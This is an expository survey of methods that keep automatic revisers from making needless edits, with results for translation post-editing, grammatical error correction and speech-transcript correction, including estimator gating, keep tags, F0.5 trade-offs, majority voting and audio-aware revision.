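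Deciding beforehand whether a draft needs editing is difficult when editors disagree about what needs changing. On the Sinhala literary drafts, Wijesiri and colleagues measured how often an estimator ranked a draft that needed editing above one that did not, where 50% is chance. An estimator they fine-tuned for the purpose reached 74.5%, an off-the-shelf version of COMET reached 58%, and a measure of how closely the draft matched the source in meaning reached 45%.

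A much larger model did little better as a gate. The team asked GPT-5.2 to decide whether each draft needed an edit before making one. When it flagged a draft, it was right 75% of the time, only two points more than if it had flagged every draft. The final TER was 36.75, nearly 12 points worse than keeping every draft unchanged. Some of that gap is probably because TER penalises good translations worded differently from the reference. But a gate that flags nearly every draft cannot stop a reviser that rewrites freely from changing good ones.

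Deciding beforehand whether to edit does not always save computation. Wang and Wu (2026), in *Diagnose, Then Repair*, describe an Amazon system in which Claude Opus 4.5 examines each draft and passes it on for revision only if it finds an error. In a sample of 50 texts, the examination took a median of 7.8 seconds, while the edit, by the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.5, took 3.1. Checking every draft this way takes longer than editing every draft, so the check is worthwhile only if it leads to better decisions. Wang and Wu suggest storing past diagnoses and reusing them for similar texts, since product descriptions are so repetitive.

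The WMT contest organisers have since made this decision a separate task. In 2025, their third evaluation task was to correct drafts. At WMT (2026), it was to judge whether a translation is free of errors and so could be published without further human work. The measure is the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect answers and 0 for answers unrelated to the truth. By convention, a system that gives every draft the same label also scores 0, so always keeping or always revising drafts earns no credit.

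### Choosing between the draft and the edit

Huawei's entry to the 2024 WMT correction task, described in *HW-TSC's Participation in the WMT 2024 QEAPE Task* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), revised Hindi drafts with a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and Tamil drafts with a translation network the team had trained itself. A quality estimator, COMETKiwi, then scored the draft and the edit, and the system returned whichever scored higher. The table gives TER on development data (lower is better).

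| Policy | English–Hindi | English–Tamil |
|---|---|---|
| Always keep | 58.44 | 29.63 |
| Always revise | 36.01 | 45.31 |
| Estimator chooses | 43.77 | 27.66 |

In Tamil the reviser was poor, and revising every draft made the translations far worse. The estimator rejected enough bad revisions to score about two points higher than keeping every draft, so it must also have accepted some useful ones. In Hindi the drafts were poor and the reviser was good. The estimator still scored well above keeping every draft, but it lost more than a third of the gain from revising them all. Yu and colleagues suspect that COMETKiwi is not accurate enough for Hindi.

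The development data supported revising every draft in Hindi and using the estimator to choose in Tamil. On the official test sets, Huawei's entry lowered TER from 46.36 to 30.37 in Hindi and from 24.71 to 24.24 in Tamil. The improvement was again larger where the drafts were weaker.

The 2025 task drew its drafts from many translation systems, some of them built on large language models such as GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3. Each draft came with a quality score and error annotations. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) explains that the ranking depended on the change in COMET, a learned metric that compares a translation with both its source and a reference. The organisers also reported the gain in COMET divided by the amount of editing, which favours systems that improve drafts with few changes.

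The winning system, described in *Can QE-informed (Re)Translation lead to Error Correction?* (Padmanabhan, 2025), translated every source text from scratch instead of editing the draft. It used up to six open models with about 4 to 9 billion parameters each. COMETKiwi scored the new translations and the original draft, and the system returned the highest-scoring one. It kept the original for 2,829 of about 6,000 texts and took nearly all of its replacements from one model, TowerPlus-9B. COMET scores rose by 0.0201 on average, with the largest gain in Icelandic (0.0365) and the smallest in Japanese (0.0103).

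The system left 47% of the drafts unchanged, which preserved many good translations from stronger systems. But when it intervened, it replaced the whole text, including the parts that were already right. That may be acceptable for a web page nobody has read yet, but it would be a nuisance for a contract a lawyer has already checked. Padmanabhan also calls the method impractical because it runs several large models and discards most of what they write.

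In both contests, the systems chose whichever of the draft and the edit scored higher, even if the difference was tiny. This amounts to setting λ, the weight of damage relative to repair, to 1. A developer who wanted a more conservative policy could require the edit to score higher than the draft by a set margin, and tune that margin on corrected examples.

### Marking the words that may change

An estimator can also work within a sentence, protecting the correct parts of a draft while the reviser repairs the rest. In *Giving the Old a Fresh Spin*, Deoghare, Kanojia and Bhattacharyya (2025) built this into decoding, the step in which a trained reviser writes its output. An estimator first tags each word of the draft as OK or BAD, and every unbroken run of OK words becomes a phrase that the final translation must contain. The search tracks which phrases each candidate translation includes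 and accepts a finished candidate only if it contains all of them. The reviser needs no retraining.

| TER (lower is better) | German | Hindi | Marathi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft unchanged | 19.06 | 47.43 | 22.93 |
| Reviser alone | 18.91 | 21.48 | 19.39 |
| Reviser must keep words tagged OK | 18.26 | 19.62 | 17.95 |
| Same, with perfectly accurate tags | 17.74 | 19.43 | 17.31 |
| Reviser with Unbabel's penalty | 18.38 | 19.41 | 18.16 |

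Requiring the phrases lowered TER by 0.65, 1.86 and 1.44 points compared with the reviser alone. The German result is the most informative about restraint, because the reviser alone improved on the drafts by only 0.15 points and requiring the phrases raised the total gain to 0.80. In Hindi, the reviser alone produced nearly all of the improvement.

The row with perfectly accurate tags serves as a word-level version of the perfect-gate ceiling. The real estimator achieved about 56% of the possible improvement in German, 91% in Hindi and 69% in Marathi. Unbabel's penalty, which uses no estimator, came within about 0.2 points of the real estimator's score in German and Marathi and slightly exceeded it in Hindi. For a team without a good word-level estimator in its language, the simple penalty may be the sensible choice.

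If the estimator tags a wrong word as OK, the reviser has to keep the mistake, even if it would have corrected it. Tagging a correct word as BAD lets the reviser change the word but doesn't force it to.

Padmanabhan tried a scheme in 2025 with the opposite weakness. It replaced the marked errors in a draft with blanks and asked TowerPlus-9B to fill them in. Drafts with a quality score of 0.90 or more stayed as they were, and those at 0.50 or below had everything marked blanked out. In between, the system blanked out only the serious errors, if there were any. The prompt barred the model from reusing the removed words, so it had to replace even good words that were marked by mistake. COMET fell in all six languages, by 0.0108 on average. Mistaken marks were only part of the problem. Some outputs also contained leftover placeholders and stray text from the prompt, and many of the drafts came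 from models much larger than TowerPlus-9B.

Amazon's system gives its post-editor more information. For each error, the evaluator records the faulty words, the type and severity of the error, and a suggested replacement. Wang and Wu's "edit contract" requires the evaluator to propose minimal replacements and the post-editor to change only what the evaluator has flagged. The evaluator also sees approved translations of similar texts from the company's archive. Wang and Wu tested the system on e-commerce texts that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had translated from English into six languages.

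With Claude Opus 4.5 as evaluator and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as post-editor, COMET (here on a scale of 100) rose from 86.39 to 89.93 in German and from 87.76 to 90.80 in Chinese. Most of the gain came from the translations retrieved from the archive. Without them, the same models with the same edit contract reached only 86.57 in German and 88.86 in Chinese. The retrieved translations probably showed the evaluator which terms Amazon uses, information that careful editing alone could not have supplied.

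The case for separating diagnosis from repair is weaker than the paper suggests. When Opus 4.5 did both jobs in one step, with the same retrieved examples, it scored lower than the two-model system in German, Chinese and Spanish but higher in French, Italian and Japanese, though by only 0.02 points in French.

A second round of editing rarely helped. Seven models each checked the German output of the first round and revised any text they flagged as still containing errors. COMET fell for five of them, stayed level for one and rose by 0.14 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which also flagged the most texts (31.8%). The most lenient models flagged only 5.1%. One of these, GPT OSS 120B, lowered the average score by 1.86 points. If it changed only the texts it flagged, those texts lost about 36 points on average, which looks more like broken output than needless rephrasing.

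### Using related metrics to choose and to score

An estimator's mistakes are harder to see when the same estimator, or a closely related one, measures the result. Suppose a system returns either the draft or the edit, whichever COMETKiwi scores higher, and then reports the average COMETKiwi score. That average cannot fall below the drafts' average, because the system replaces a draft only when the score goes up. Even if both versions are equally good, picking the higher score raises the average by about 0.028 when each score contains an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.05. Adding more candidates makes this false gain larger.

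The 2025 winner avoided the simplest form of this problem because it used COMETKiwi to choose translations and was scored with COMET, which compares them with references. But Lavie and colleagues note that that year's versions of the two metrics were trained on the same collection of human ratings, so they may well overrate the same kinds of translation. Some of the winning 0.0201 could therefore come from shared errors, and Padmanabhan acknowledges that how much is unknown without human evaluation. The organisers found that correction systems often raised quality scores while moving away from the wording of human references, and warn that such gains may not match what people prefer.

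Errors can also enter before revision begins. In the 2024 task, teams trained on quality scores from human raters, but the test drafts came with scores from a COMET model (WMT, 2024). A reviser that had learned to rely on the human scores would have relied just as much on the automatic ones.

Even related metrics can give opposite results for the same edits. In Italian and Japanese, all seven of Amazon's post-editors raised COMET scores and lowered COMETKiwi scores. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the Italian COMET score rose by 3.69 and the COMETKiwi score fell by 1.65. One possible reason is that both the references and the retrieved examples came from the company's translation archive. Edits towards the house style would bring a text closer to the reference, which COMET uses and COMETKiwi does not. If Amazon had used COMETKiwi to choose between draft and edit, it would probably have rejected many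 changes that its own translators would have made.

The best choice of evaluator also depends on the metric. Wang and Wu tried four Claude models as evaluators for French, with the same post-editor each time. The edits scored highest on COMET when Claude Opus 4.5 had found the errors and lowest when Claude 3.5 Haiku had. On COMETKiwi, Haiku ranked first and Opus third.

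## Grammar correction, where "keep" is a label the model learns

In grammatical error correction, the base predictor is replaced by a person, who writes a sentence, often in a second language. The reviser corrects the mistakes and leaves everything else alone. Most words are already right, so the reviser's most common correct decision is to keep a word. Unbabel's translation reviser could keep a word only by writing it out again. A grammar corrector published in 2020 by Grammarly, which makes writing software, includes "keep" in its list of possible edits.

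### One tag for every word

*GECToR* (Omelianchuk, Atrasevych and colleagues, 2020) describes a model that assigns each token (here roughly a word) one of 5,000 tags instead of writing a new sentence. One tag keeps the token and one deletes it. Another 3,802 replace it with a particular word, and 1,167 add a particular word or punctuation mark after it. The remaining 29 make general changes, such as turning a plural noun into a singular or joining two words with a hyphen. Together, the tags cover 98.1% of the errors in CoNLL-2014, a standard test set.

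Each training example pairs an original sentence with its human correction. A program matches each original token to the words that replace it, then lists the edits that turn the token into those words. Each token can have only one tag, so the program takes the first edit that is not "keep". The paper's example is "A ten years old boy go school", corrected to "A ten-year-old boy goes to school."

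| Token | Edits needed | Training tag |
|---|---|---|
| A | none | keep |
| ten | join to the next word with a hyphen | join with hyphen |
| years | make singular, join with a hyphen | make singular |
| old | none | keep |
| boy | none | keep |
| go | change to "goes", add "to" | change to "goes" form |
| school | add a full stop | add "." |

The model makes the remaining edits by running again on its own output. In the paper's example, the first pass gives "A ten-years old boy goes school", the second gives "A ten-year-old boy goes to school", and the third adds the full stop.

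The model is trained as an ordinary classifier. It assigns a probability to every tag for each token, and training raises the probability of the tag that came from the human correction. That tag is "keep" wherever the editor left a word alone, so the model learns from correct labels for decisions not to edit as well as for edits, and nobody has to set a reward for leaving words unchanged. Mozannar and Sontag similarly made deferring to an expert an additional label.

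The model trains first on 9 million sentences with artificial errors, then on real sentences that all contain errors, and finally on a mix of sentences with and without errors. In an error-free sentence, the correct tag for every token is "keep". The final stage raised both the share of the model's edits that were correct and the share of errors it fixed. That stage also used a smaller, higher-quality dataset, so the error-free sentences may not explain all of the improvement.

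Two adjustments make the trained model less likely to change text. One adds a constant, 0.35 in the best single model, to the probability of "keep". Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.60 to replacing "go" with "goes" and 0.30 to "keep". The constant raises "keep" to 0.65, so "go" stays. The other adjustment uses a separate output that estimates the probability of an error. If the estimate for a sentence is below 0.66, the whole sentence stays unchanged.

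Adding a constant to the probability of "keep" has a different effect from raising λ, the weight of damage relative to repair. Suppose "keep" has a probability of 0.05 and the best edit has 0.38, with the rest spread over other edits. The word is almost certainly wrong, so even a λ of 5 would allow the edit. GECToR keeps the word, because its constant of 0.35 raises "keep" to 0.40. The constant holds back doubtful edits to wrong words as well as risky edits to correct ones, and the usual metric for grammar correction rewards both kinds of caution.

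### A metric that favours caution

That metric, F0.5, combines precision and recall. Precision (P) is the share of the corrector's edits that match a human editor's, and recall (R) is the share of the human editor's edits that the corrector also made. *LangMark* based both measures on whether a draft was changed at all, but here the edit itself has to match.

F0.5 = 1.25 · P · R / (0.25 · P + R)

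The formula treats precision as twice as important as recall. The usual reason, given in *Neural Grammatical Error Correction for Romanian* (Cotet, Ruseti and Dascalu, 2020), is that a corrector should suggest a change only when it is quite sure, and that a missed error matters less than a wrong change.

The results for GECToR on CoNLL-2014 show the effect. Without the two adjustments it is an eager corrector, and with them it is a cautious one. (F1 is the same kind of average with precision and recall weighted equally.)

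| | Eager | Cautious |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 66.7% | 77.5% |
| Recall | 49.9% | 40.1% |
| Matching edits per 100 human edits | 50 | 40 |
| Other edits per 100 human edits | 25 | 12 |
| F1 | 57.1 | 52.9 |
| F0.5 | 62.5 | 65.3 |

The cautious version gives up 10 matching edits to avoid 13 others. F1 falls by about four points and F0.5 rises by about three.

The formula also determines how sure a corrector should be before it makes an edit, and weaker correctors can gain from less certain edits. If a human editor made N edits and the corrector made E, of which M match, F0.5 equals 1.25M / (E + 0.25N). One more edit raises the expected score if its chance of matching is more than 0.8 times the current score. A corrector scoring 65 should therefore make an edit if it has more than a 52% chance of matching, while one scoring 25 needs only more than a 20% chance.

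F0.5 also gives the always-keep baseline a score of 0 because it makes no edits, although this baseline was hard to beat in the translation contests. Precision can be used to compare a corrector roughly with the baseline. If every edit that doesn't match a reference edit does damage, and damage counts the same as repair (λ = 1), a corrector improves on the original text only when its precision is above 50%.

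### From too few corrections to too many

On the test set of BEA-2019, a contest that mostly used learners' writing, GECToR had a precision of 79.2% and a recall of 53.9%. It missed nearly half of the errors, but its edits were usually right. Large language models had the opposite problem. *Leveraging What's Overfixed* (Park, Do and Lee, 2025) lists a 2023 result for GPT-3.5 on the same test, with a precision of 34.6% and a recall of 69.7%. GPT-3.5 fixed more errors, but about two-thirds of its edits did not match the reference corrections.

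Newer models are better but still edit too freely when given a simple prompt. *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (Karpo and Chernodub, 2026) tested seven models, including the strongest from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in early 2026. When asked only to fix all grammar and spelling errors, Gemini 3.1 Pro had a precision of about 53% on the BEA-2019 test.

Telling a model to make minimal edits and not to paraphrase greatly reduces how much it edits, but many of the edits it drops are ones that human annotators made too. On the BEA-2019 development data, this instruction raised Claude Opus 4.6's precision from 57.6% to 70.2% but cut its recall from 51.1% to 30.7%. For every 100 human edits, the model made about 20 fewer edits that matched them and about 25 fewer that didn't, and F0.5 barely changed (56.2 to 55.8).

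Opus 4.6 left enough sentences alone overall. With a fuller prompt that added examples and a list of error types, it left 48% of sentences unchanged, while only about a third of sentences in training data from the same collection needed no edit. But a third of the edits it made did not match the human editor's.

Putting several unrelated sentences into one prompt also made most of the models edit less. Gemini 3.1 Pro left 34% of sentences unchanged when it received them one at a time and 51% when it received 120 at once. The three strongest models had their best F0.5 at about 15 sentences per prompt. Karpo and Chernodub suspect that a longer input leaves the model less attention for each sentence, but they did not test this. They also report that fluency scores fell as batches grew. Their measure gives an unchanged sentence 0 and a more fluent one 1, so the average tends to fall whenever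 a model leaves more sentences unchanged.

Gemini 3.1 Pro reached an F0.5 of 78.3 on the BEA-2019 test with batching and a prompt refined over about a hundred trials on a smaller Gemini model. The best single model trained for the task, whose training data included a growing share of sentences that needed no edit, scored 78.7. The refined prompt describes every unnecessary edit as a mistake. When Karpo and Chernodub used it with the much smaller Qwen3-8B, recall fell to 6.8%, close to never editing.

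### Training a second model to undo the excess

Another approach lets the first corrector edit freely and trains a second model to undo the edits the first should not have made. *LM-Combiner* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in Chinese. The original sentence says that people at a banquet "tasted" food, song and dance. A corrector changes "tasted" to "enjoyed", which is right, but also changes "banquet" to "party". LM-Combiner, built on the small language model GPT-2, reads both versions and writes a third that keeps "enjoyed" and restores "banquet".

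The model needs realistic examples of over-correction to learn from. A corrector makes few such mistakes on sentences it has trained on, so Wang and colleagues split the data into four parts, trained a corrector on three and collected its corrections on the fourth, repeating this for each part. They then added any human edits that the corrector missed. Each training input therefore contained every correct edit plus some needless ones, and the model only had to learn which edits to undo. Without the added edits, recall on validation data was about three points lower.

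On the test set of FCGEC, a collection of sentences by native Chinese speakers, LM-Combiner rewrote the corrector's output and raised precision from 37.5% to 55.7%, while recall stayed at about 39%. F0.5 rose by 13.5 points, from 37.8 to 51.3. The 5.8-point gain that Wang and colleagues report is relative to the best earlier system. A simpler filter, which used an untrained GPT-2 to pick the most probable combination of edits, reached a slightly higher precision of 58.2% but cut recall to 25.6%. LM-Combiner could remove needless edits without losing the useful ones because it had learned from the corrector's own mistakes.

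Park and colleagues deliberately make GPT-3.5 over-correct. Their method, PoCO, prompts it to "find as many errors as you can", then passes the original and over-corrected sentences to T5, a 770-million-parameter model they fine-tuned to write the final version.

T5 learns from two target sentences for each example. Suppose a learner writes "She like music and play guitar every days", and GPT-3.5 returns "She likes songs and plays guitar every days". One target is the human correction, "She likes music and plays guitar every day". The other, which Park and colleagues call the recovered target, is "She likes music and plays guitar every days". It keeps GPT-3.5's correct edits, undoes the change from "music" to "songs", and leaves in "every days", the error GPT-3.5 missed. To separate undoing from correcting, LM-Combiner adds the missing edits to the input, while PoCO leaves them out of one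 target.

On the BEA-2019 test, the over-corrected text had a precision of 51.9% and a recall of 69.4%. After T5 revised it, precision rose to 78.0% and recall fell to 67.8%, which raised F0.5 from 54.6 to 75.7. With only the human corrections as targets, F0.5 was 73.0. On CoNLL-2014, PoCO scored 65.1, below several tuned models that used no over-correction.

The new instruction had a modest effect. On the BEA-2019 development data, it raised GPT-3.5's recall from 51.7% to 54.8% and lowered its precision from 52.8% to 48.2%, so most of the overcorrection was already there. The trained second model mattered more. Precision fell further when Park and colleagues replaced T5 with prompted general models, including GPT-4 Turbo.

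### Keeping the edits that recur

Edit-level majority voting needs no training. In *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction* (Goto, Sakai and Watanabe, 2026), one model corrects the same sentence eight times, with some randomness in each attempt. A program extracts the edits from each version and applies to the original only those that appear in at least a set number of versions. The idea is that a missing verb ending has one obvious fix, while a model can polish a phrase in many ways and will seldom choose the same one twice.

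One learner wrote that students "can not get away from the sunshine, beach, and travelling" when "the semester start". In a single attempt, Llama 3.1 8B corrected "start" to "starts", but it also changed "can not" to "can't", put "the" before "beach", switched "travelling" to the American spelling and added irrelevant text at the end. Requiring two votes removed the irrelevant text, and requiring seven removed every change except the correction to "starts".

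The table shows how many edits each remedy made per 100 human edits, first those that matched the human edits and then all others. The test sets differ, so comparisons within a row are more reliable than comparisons between rows.

| Remedy and test set | Before | After | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal-edit prompt, Opus 4.6, BEA-2019 development | 51 / 38 | 31 / 13 | 56.2 → 55.8 |
| LM-Combiner, FCGEC | 39 / 65 | 39 / 31 | 37.8 → 51.3 |
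| PoCO, BEA-2019 | 69 / 64 | 68 / 19 | 54.6 → 75.7 |
| Voting, Qwen3-8B, BEA-2019 | 63 / 52 | 54 / 19 | 56.3 → 68.7 |
| Voting, Llama 3.1 8B, CWEB-G | 62 / 249 | 33 / 54 | 22.9 → 36.9 |

The two trained remedies removed at least half of the non-matching edits while losing almost none of the matching ones. Voting and prompting lost more matching edits, though voting removed many more non-matching edits than prompting did for each matching edit lost.

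CWEB-G, a set of website text with few errors, is the hardest test of restraint. Voting improved Llama's F0.5 there by 14 points, but voting removes a model's random changes, not the ones it makes consistently. Even when an edit had to appear in all eight attempts, 62% of Llama's edits did not match the reference, so by this count the text would have been better left alone.

Voting can also remove too much. On German learner texts that needed many corrections, it lowered F0.5 for all three models tested, by almost seven points for Qwen3-8B. Voting also requires the model to generate eight corrections per sentence instead of one.

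### Whether the needless edits are really needless

All these figures count an edit as a mistake if it does not match the reference. Most datasets have only one or two references per sentence, and the human editors who wrote them were usually told to change as little as possible. *JELV* (Zhan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that even short sentences have more than a thousand valid corrections on average. Some of the measured over-correction must therefore be valid edits that the references don't include.

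Zhan and colleagues built a dataset of edits missing from the references and had language experts judge many of them. An edit counted as valid if it was grammatical, preserved or clarified the meaning, and made the sentence more fluent. The dataset lists 1,459 of 2,797 edits as valid, but 835 of those came from human references and nobody judged them again. Of the other 1,962, the experts accepted 624, or 32%. That figure is only a rough guide to how often a corrector's edits are valid when they don't match the references, because 844 of the judged edits came from a separate collection of essay revisions.

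If the same 32% of non-matching edits were valid everywhere, Opus 4.6's precision with the simple prompt would rise from 58% to about 71%. Llama's precision on CWEB-G would rise from 20% to about 45% without voting, and from 38% to about 58% with voting. Voting would therefore move Llama past the break-even point of 50%, from harmful to useful. Over-correction would be smaller than it looks but still substantial.

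References can also miss plain errors. Staruch and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction*, used Llama 3 70B to remove stray spaces from reference sentences. The model made other changes in fewer than 10% of the sentences, and on a first look most of those changes fixed errors that the human annotator had left uncorrected.

The strongest support for the objection comes from comparisons with human preferences. In *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone*, Ryu, Jo and colleagues (2026) tested ERRANT, the standard program for matching edits to references, against people's rankings of 12 correctors. The correlation was 0.39, but it fell to −0.58 when they added two sets of fluent human rewrites. Two outliers can greatly change a correlation among 14 items, but individual comparisons also showed a mismatch. When people chose between a rewrite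 and a conventional correction, ERRANT's scores matched their choice only 39.8% of the time, which is below chance.

But a reader's preference doesn't show whether an edit was needed. People comparing two finished sentences may well prefer the smoother one, while a student needs to see which words were wrong. Changing "banquet" to "party" doesn't correct an error, and adding text after the end of a sentence damages it. Ryu and colleagues themselves warn against treating fluency as proof of a good correction.

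Zhan and colleagues propose a score that separates the cases. A trained classifier first identifies valid edits among those that failed to match, and these count as correct. The score then divides the remaining edits into failed attempts to fix real errors and changes to text that was already right, with a separate weight for the unnecessary changes. Developers could set that weight high in software for language learners and low in software for polishing emails.

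## Speech transcripts, and what the reviser can hear

The recording is the best evidence of what a speaker said, but a language model that tidies a transcript usually has only the speech recogniser's text. It must guess from the sentence's meaning which words the recogniser got wrong, and an unusual word that the speaker really used can look just like an error.

The standard score for transcripts is word error rate (WER). An evaluator aligns the transcript with a reference and counts the words that the transcript replaced, left out or added. NIST's *ASR Metrics*, a page from the US standards institute, gives the formula:

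WER = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words in the reference

A lower word error rate (WER) is better, and the always-keep baseline has the same WER as the recogniser. In the translation contests, the reference was a light edit of the draft, which favoured leaving the draft unchanged. A speech reference normally records what the speaker said, regardless of what the recogniser wrote, so WER is less biased towards leaving the output unchanged.

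### Splitting a change in error rate into three parts

Kudryavtsev, Borodin and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts*, compare each reference word with the transcript before and after revision. A word that was wrong and becomes right is a repair, and a word that was right and becomes wrong is damage. Inserted words correspond to nothing in the reference, so they need a separate term:

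fall in WER = (repaired words − damaged words + insertions removed) / words in the reference

The last term in the numerator is negative if the reviser adds more insertions than it removes. Apart from that term, this is the same identity that links repair and damage to accuracy, applied to words instead of whole outputs.

The formula is exact, but it does not count a change from one wrong word to another. In one medical recording, the recogniser wrote "oxyconosol" for oxiconazole, an antifungal drug. The reviser, which did not have the audio, changed this to "oxycontin", an opioid painkiller. All three terms stay at zero, although a pharmacist would probably question "oxyconosol" and might not question "oxycontin".

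The study also reports a break rate, the share of error-free transcripts that gain at least one error. This is the damage rate γ measured on whole transcripts.

### The same model with and without the recording

The main reviser was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model that accepts both text and audio. It revised either its own transcript or one from a separate recogniser (GigaAM for Russian, a version of OpenAI's Whisper for English). It did each job once with the recording and once without. The test material was 2,260 Russian utterances of scientific text in a synthetic voice, 270 clips from Russian audiobooks and 284 clips of English medical dictation.

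| Transcript under revision | WER, always keep | WER, revised without audio | WER, revised with audio | Break rate, without → with audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own draft, synthetic | 2.39 | 5.17 | 2.25 | 31.9% → 2.6% |
| Own draft, audiobooks | 10.04 | 9.66 | 9.21 | 16.3% → 1.0% |
| Own draft, medical | 17.65 | 16.77 | 16.86 | 12.8% → 2.3% |
| Recogniser's, synthetic | 3.95 | 3.26 | 1.78 | 18.1% → 2.6% |
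| Recogniser's, audiobooks | 7.29 | 6.81 | 5.64 | 4.0% → 3.0% |
| Recogniser's, medical | 16.06 | 16.11 | 14.54 | 13.8% → 6.9% |

In one medical clip, Gemini's draft correctly read "loss of hair". Gemini changed it to "loss of hearing" when revising without the recording, but left it alone when it had the recording. Both phrases describe plausible complaints, and nothing in the text shows which one the speaker mentioned.

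On the synthetic material, 79% of Gemini's drafts were already perfect. Revision without audio broke 31.9% of those, or about 25% of all transcripts. Only 21% of the drafts contained errors, so even repairing every faulty draft would have left fewer perfect transcripts than before. With audio, the reviser would have needed to repair only about 10% of the faulty drafts to break even. The share of scientific terms transcribed correctly fell from 69.0% in Gemini's drafts to 66.1% after revision without audio, and was 69.3% after revision with audio.

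### Why the average error rate hid the damage

On Gemini's own medical drafts, revising without audio gave a slightly lower WER than revising with it, even though it broke more than five times as large a share of the correct transcripts. Adding the audio cut damage by 1.72 points and repair by 0.74, which together would have lowered WER by almost a point. But it also left more insertions in the transcript, which raised WER by 1.08 points and cancelled the gain.

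Most of those insertions came from spacing. The reference has "postoperative" where the draft has "post operative", and WER counts this as one wrong word and one insertion. Without the audio, Gemini joined the two halves, which removed both errors. With the audio, it left them apart, since a recording can't show whether a compound has a space. The two final sets of transcripts differed by about 44 inserted words, 40 of which were halves of split compounds. Kudryavtsev and colleagues note that a score that ignored such spacing, along with fillers like "uh", could reverse the comparison.

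On the audiobooks, the audio prevented 0.88 points of damage but also lost 0.50 points of repair, which left a difference in WER too small to distinguish from chance. The break rates for the audiobooks and the medical dictation should be treated with some caution, because they are based on few error-free transcripts and have no confidence intervals.

### Why the audio reduced repair in one setting and raised it in the other

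Giving Gemini the audio lowered damage in both settings. Repair fell on all three corpora when Gemini revised its own drafts, but rose on all three when it revised the recogniser's transcripts, by 0.09 points on the synthetic speech, 0.95 on the audiobooks and 1.25 on the medical dictation.

Kudryavtsev and colleagues suggest that Gemini's draft already reflects what it extracted from the recording, so giving it the same recording again adds no evidence, much as rereading its own answer to a reasoning problem adds none. The recording does add evidence when Gemini revises another system's transcript, because Gemini can interpret the audio independently. The other system transcribed "seizure" as "see you soon", and Gemini corrected the error only when it had the recording. When Gemini revised its own drafts, having the audio could even prevent a good correction. It had written "forxa" for the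 diabetes drug Forxiga, and it corrected the name from the text and its knowledge of drugs alone, but kept "forxa" when it also had the recording.

The data also fit the possibility that Gemini ignored its draft and transcribed the recording again. That would produce nearly the same text, with few errors added and few corrected.

The conclusion is further limited because the prompts changed along with the audio. Without the recording, the prompt told Gemini to edit the transcript cautiously, for example by leaving a fragment unchanged if unsure. With the recording, the prompt told it to transcribe the speech and trust the audio if it clearly disagreed with the recogniser. For the recogniser's transcripts, the text-only prompt also forbade adding or deleting words, which ruled out changing "see you soon" to "seizure". Some of the extra repair may therefore come from the looser prompt.

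Kudryavtsev and colleagues argue that the prompts worked against their finding on damage, because the text-only prompts were stricter. This is uncertain, since asking a model to correct a text may encourage changes that asking it to transcribe does not, even if the prompt also urges caution. Wording alone clearly affected the results. When Gemini transcribed the medical clips again with a new prompt and no draft, WER fell by 2.53 points, more than it did with any revision on those clips. Isolating the effect of the audio would require using the same prompt with and without the audio.

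Voxtral-Small-24B, an open-weight model from 2025, rarely edited and did not show Gemini's pattern. Without audio, it reduced the errors in only 1.5% to 3.8% of its faulty drafts, compared with 24% to 28% for Gemini. Adding the audio raised its repairs in all six comparisons, including those on its own drafts, which counts against the idea that hearing the audio again can't help a model improve its own draft. Damage fell in three comparisons and rose in three, but a model that makes so few edits has little damage to prevent. Voxtral's drafts were also much worse than Gemini's, with a WER of 43.9% on the medical clips, which left far more to repair.

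A third model, GPT Audio, had both the recording and the recogniser's transcript but raised WER by more than eight points on two of the three corpora, so access to the recording does not guarantee conservative editing. Kudryavtsev and colleagues propose that audio leads a model that edits too much to make fewer changes and a model that edits too little to make more repairs, but they call this a hypothesis because it is based on two models.

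### Passing on the recogniser's doubts

A reviser without the recording can still get some information about it if the recogniser provides a confidence score for each word. Hernandez, Arias-Vergara and colleagues (2025) tested this on speech from people with dysarthria, a motor disorder that makes speech less distinct, in *Confidence-Guided Error Correction for Disordered Speech Recognition*. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 130,000 pairs of recogniser output and correct transcript, all from speakers with Parkinson's disease.

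One version of the model received only the words, while another also received a confidence score after each word, as in "HOW[1.00] MANY[0.85] RAFELLES[0.61]", where the correct transcript is "HOW MANY REFILLS". The scores reflect how widely the recogniser spread its probability over alternatives. The team also tried a hard filter, which sent a sentence to the words-only model if any word's confidence was below a threshold.

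| WER (lower is better) | Shared sentences | Individual speech | TORGO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always keep | 15.64 | 9.94 | 10.83 |
| Always revise, words only | 4.69 | 10.56 | 20.01 |
| Revise if any word is below the threshold | 4.55 | 9.87 | 10.73 |
| Revise with confidence scores in the prompt | 4.95 | 9.48 | 10.58 |

The shared sentences are texts that many participants read aloud, so the model had probably trained on most of them. The individual speech consists of commands and spontaneous remarks particular to each person. TORGO is a separate collection, with speakers who have cerebral palsy or the motor neurone disease ALS, and the model never trained on it. On TORGO, revising every sentence from the words alone nearly doubled the error rate.

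The hard filter performed best on the shared sentences, where always revising already worked very well. Its best threshold there was 90%, which lets the reviser change any sentence with a moderately doubtful word. On TORGO its best threshold was 60%, and it performed almost the same as never revising. On each test set, the best threshold made the filter behave more like whichever baseline was better. Developers can choose the threshold this way only if they have labelled examples of the same kind of speech.

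A filter also makes one decision for the whole sentence, while a model that reads the confidence scores can weigh each word. One speaker said "what apple trading at", and the recogniser transcribed "trading" as "trained". It gave the wrong word a confidence of 0.96 and the correct word "apple" only 0.93, so any threshold that flagged "trained" would also have flagged "apple". The model with scores changed only "trained", correcting it to "trading". The words-only model made the same correction but also changed "what" to "what's". In another sentence, the words-only model replaced "teased" with "asked", although the recogniser had transcribed "teased" correctly with a confidence of 0.99. Forms of "ask" appeared 424 times in the model's training data and forms of "tease" 7 times.

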